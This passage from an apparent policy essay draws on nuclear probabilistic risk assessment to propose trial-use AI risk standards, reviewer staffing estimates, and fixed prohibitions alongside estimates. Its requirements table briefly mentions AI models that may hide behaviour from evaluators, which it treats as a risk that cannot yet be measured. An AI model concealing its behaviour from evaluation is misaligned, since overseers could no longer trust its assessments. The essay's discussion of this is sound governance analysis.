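Standards bodies can publish a text before it is settled. They can issue cases to correct single requirements between editions. They can also issue a trial-use edition so that people can apply the whole text and report problems before the committee approves it.

ASME and the American Nuclear Society did this for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, issuing a standard for trial use in 2013 and approving it in 2021. The NRC issued a trial guide in March 2022, when no commercial reactor of this kind was running in the United States. The guide endorses the standard with exceptions and gives the staff's position on each technical element. Its stated purpose is to let people gain experience with it, and the NRC may then use the lessons learned to finalize it. The version issued in August 2026 extends the trial by three years.

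This precedent shows that a standard can come before operating data. It supports an AI standard less than it seems to, because the drafters could borrow from decades of PRAs for ordinary reactors. It also shows that a trial period can last too long, so an AI committee should set an end date, perhaps 18 months after publication, and then report which requirements developers could not meet.

A trial could also test whether the requirements are clear enough. The committee could give two teams the same evidence about one scenario and compare their totals. If the teams arrived at $40 million and $60 million a year, the requirements would be clear enough. If they arrived at $10 million and $500 million, the drafters should rewrite the requirements or stop asking for a total.

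Rules for newly developed methods address the freezing problem more directly. The nuclear review rules, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, require a method's developer to define its purpose and scope, base it on sound science, use relevant data, describe the uncertainties, produce reproducible results and document the method well enough for others to use it. Reviewers then judge the method against its stated purpose. They might approve SaferAI's method for ranking ransomware scenarios, but they should reject it for comparing a total with a dollar limit, given the team's own advice. A better method could later win approval for that purpose without a new edition of the standard.

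### The shortage of analysts

At the 2000 hearing, Mario Bonaca, a member of the advisory committee, warned that removing the methods from the text shifted the burden to peer reviewers. Plant owners typically had only one or two people working on PRA. Bonaca also doubted the value of the lowest grade, Category I, and said that a PRA built to it throughout "would be a dog".

Karl Fleming, one of the drafters, estimated that upgrading a minimal PRA would cost an owner about $1.5 million. Apostolakis replied that the industry was spending that much arguing about when it needed a good PRA instead of doing one. Another member pointed out that an owner would also need at least two full-time people to keep the PRA current.

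By a rough calculation, AI would need 24 to 72 full-time reviewers. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If five developers each released a model every two months, 30 such reviews a year would take 825 person-weeks, or about 18 full-time reviewers. METR's assessment covered only one subject, so reviewing the EU Code's four risks separately would take about 72 people, or 24 if only a third of the releases counted as upgrades.

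A few dozen reviewers is a small number for an industry of this size, but they would need to understand both AI and risk analysis, and some would have to leave jobs with the developers they would review. Most of the experts SaferAI approached for its study did not take part. If a standard took effect before there were enough reviewers, those available would probably be overworked and approve weak analyses. It would be safer to require peer review first for general releases and published weights, and extend it as more people qualify.

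Waiting for the analysts to appear before writing a standard is unlikely to work. In the nuclear industry, people learned to judge PRAs by reviewing them against written criteria. By the time of the hearing, more than half of the nuclear plants had undergone an industry peer review, and Fleming had taken part in about ten of these reviews. He thought that experienced reviewers could do a sound job with the high-level requirements alone. AI has few such people, so its first reviewers will need more detailed requirements.

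### Fixed rules alongside estimates

Governments could prohibit the most dangerous acts without estimating their risks. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A prohibition doesn't depend on a probability, so nobody can use an optimistic calculation to get around it.

In the 1960s General Electric wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to rely on highly dependable emergency cooling and relax its requirements for the containment, the structure that holds in radioactivity if the core melts. Wellock recounts that the AEC softened the wording but kept containment as a separate line of defense. When the core at Three Mile Island later partly melted, the containment held. General Electric also estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less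 than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated it at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

But prohibitions leave most everyday choices open, such as which of two filters to improve or whether a 36% reduction in harm is enough. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining prohibitions with estimates, as nuclear power and aviation do. They add that this is harder for AI. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, but developers train an AI model and cannot fully explain how it works, so they cannot guarantee that it will never do a particular thing. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

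Until such systems exist, fixed rules have to govern what developers do. An inspector must be able to enforce them, so "Do not publish the weights if nobody can defend an upper bound on the harm" is a better rule than "The AI model must never help to build a weapon", which no developer can guarantee. An estimate could then justify more caution than the rules require, but a low estimate should never exempt a developer from them.

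### Requirements that are ready and requirements that are not

Fleming told the hearing that his team agreed much more strongly on the high-level requirements than on the details under them. An AI committee could expect the same, and could approve its high-level requirements immediately while issuing many of the supporting requirements for trial use. The division below between requirements to approve and requirements to issue for trial use is a judgment.

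| Part of the standard | Ready now | Trial use first | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A record of the search and of every omission | Numerical limits for dropping scenarios | A test that the list is complete |
| Uplift | Full reporting of trials and their intervals | Upper values for each factor | Converting benchmark scores into success rates for use against a limit |
| Propensity | Counts of situations, trials and failures | Rates for narrow behaviors | Rates for behavior that an AI model may hide |
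| Safeguards | Tests of all layers together | Converting added time into reduced risk | Credit that lasts after theft of the weights |
| Uncertainty | Ranges, and a list of shared evidence | The calculation with errors that move together | Probabilities for unknown scenarios |
| Documentation | Nearly everything | Sealed archives | |
| Updating | Change logs and expiry dates | The 10% trigger for recalculation | |
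| Use in decisions | Ranking risks and safeguards | Comparing bounds with a limit | Central estimates as the main basis for accepting a catastrophic risk |

Critics of an early standard are largely correct if they argue that the right-hand column contains most of what matters for catastrophic risk. But the requirements in the "ready now" column would create the records drafters need to work on the rest.

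Those records are unlikely to accumulate on their own. The hundred PRAs that Budnitz mentioned existed partly because the NRC told every plant owner in 1988 to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all of them used a PRA. The EU Code and SB 53 now require AI developers to assess their risks, but both allow purely qualitative assessments. If developers produce only those, a committee that waits ten years will have few numerical risk models to learn from.
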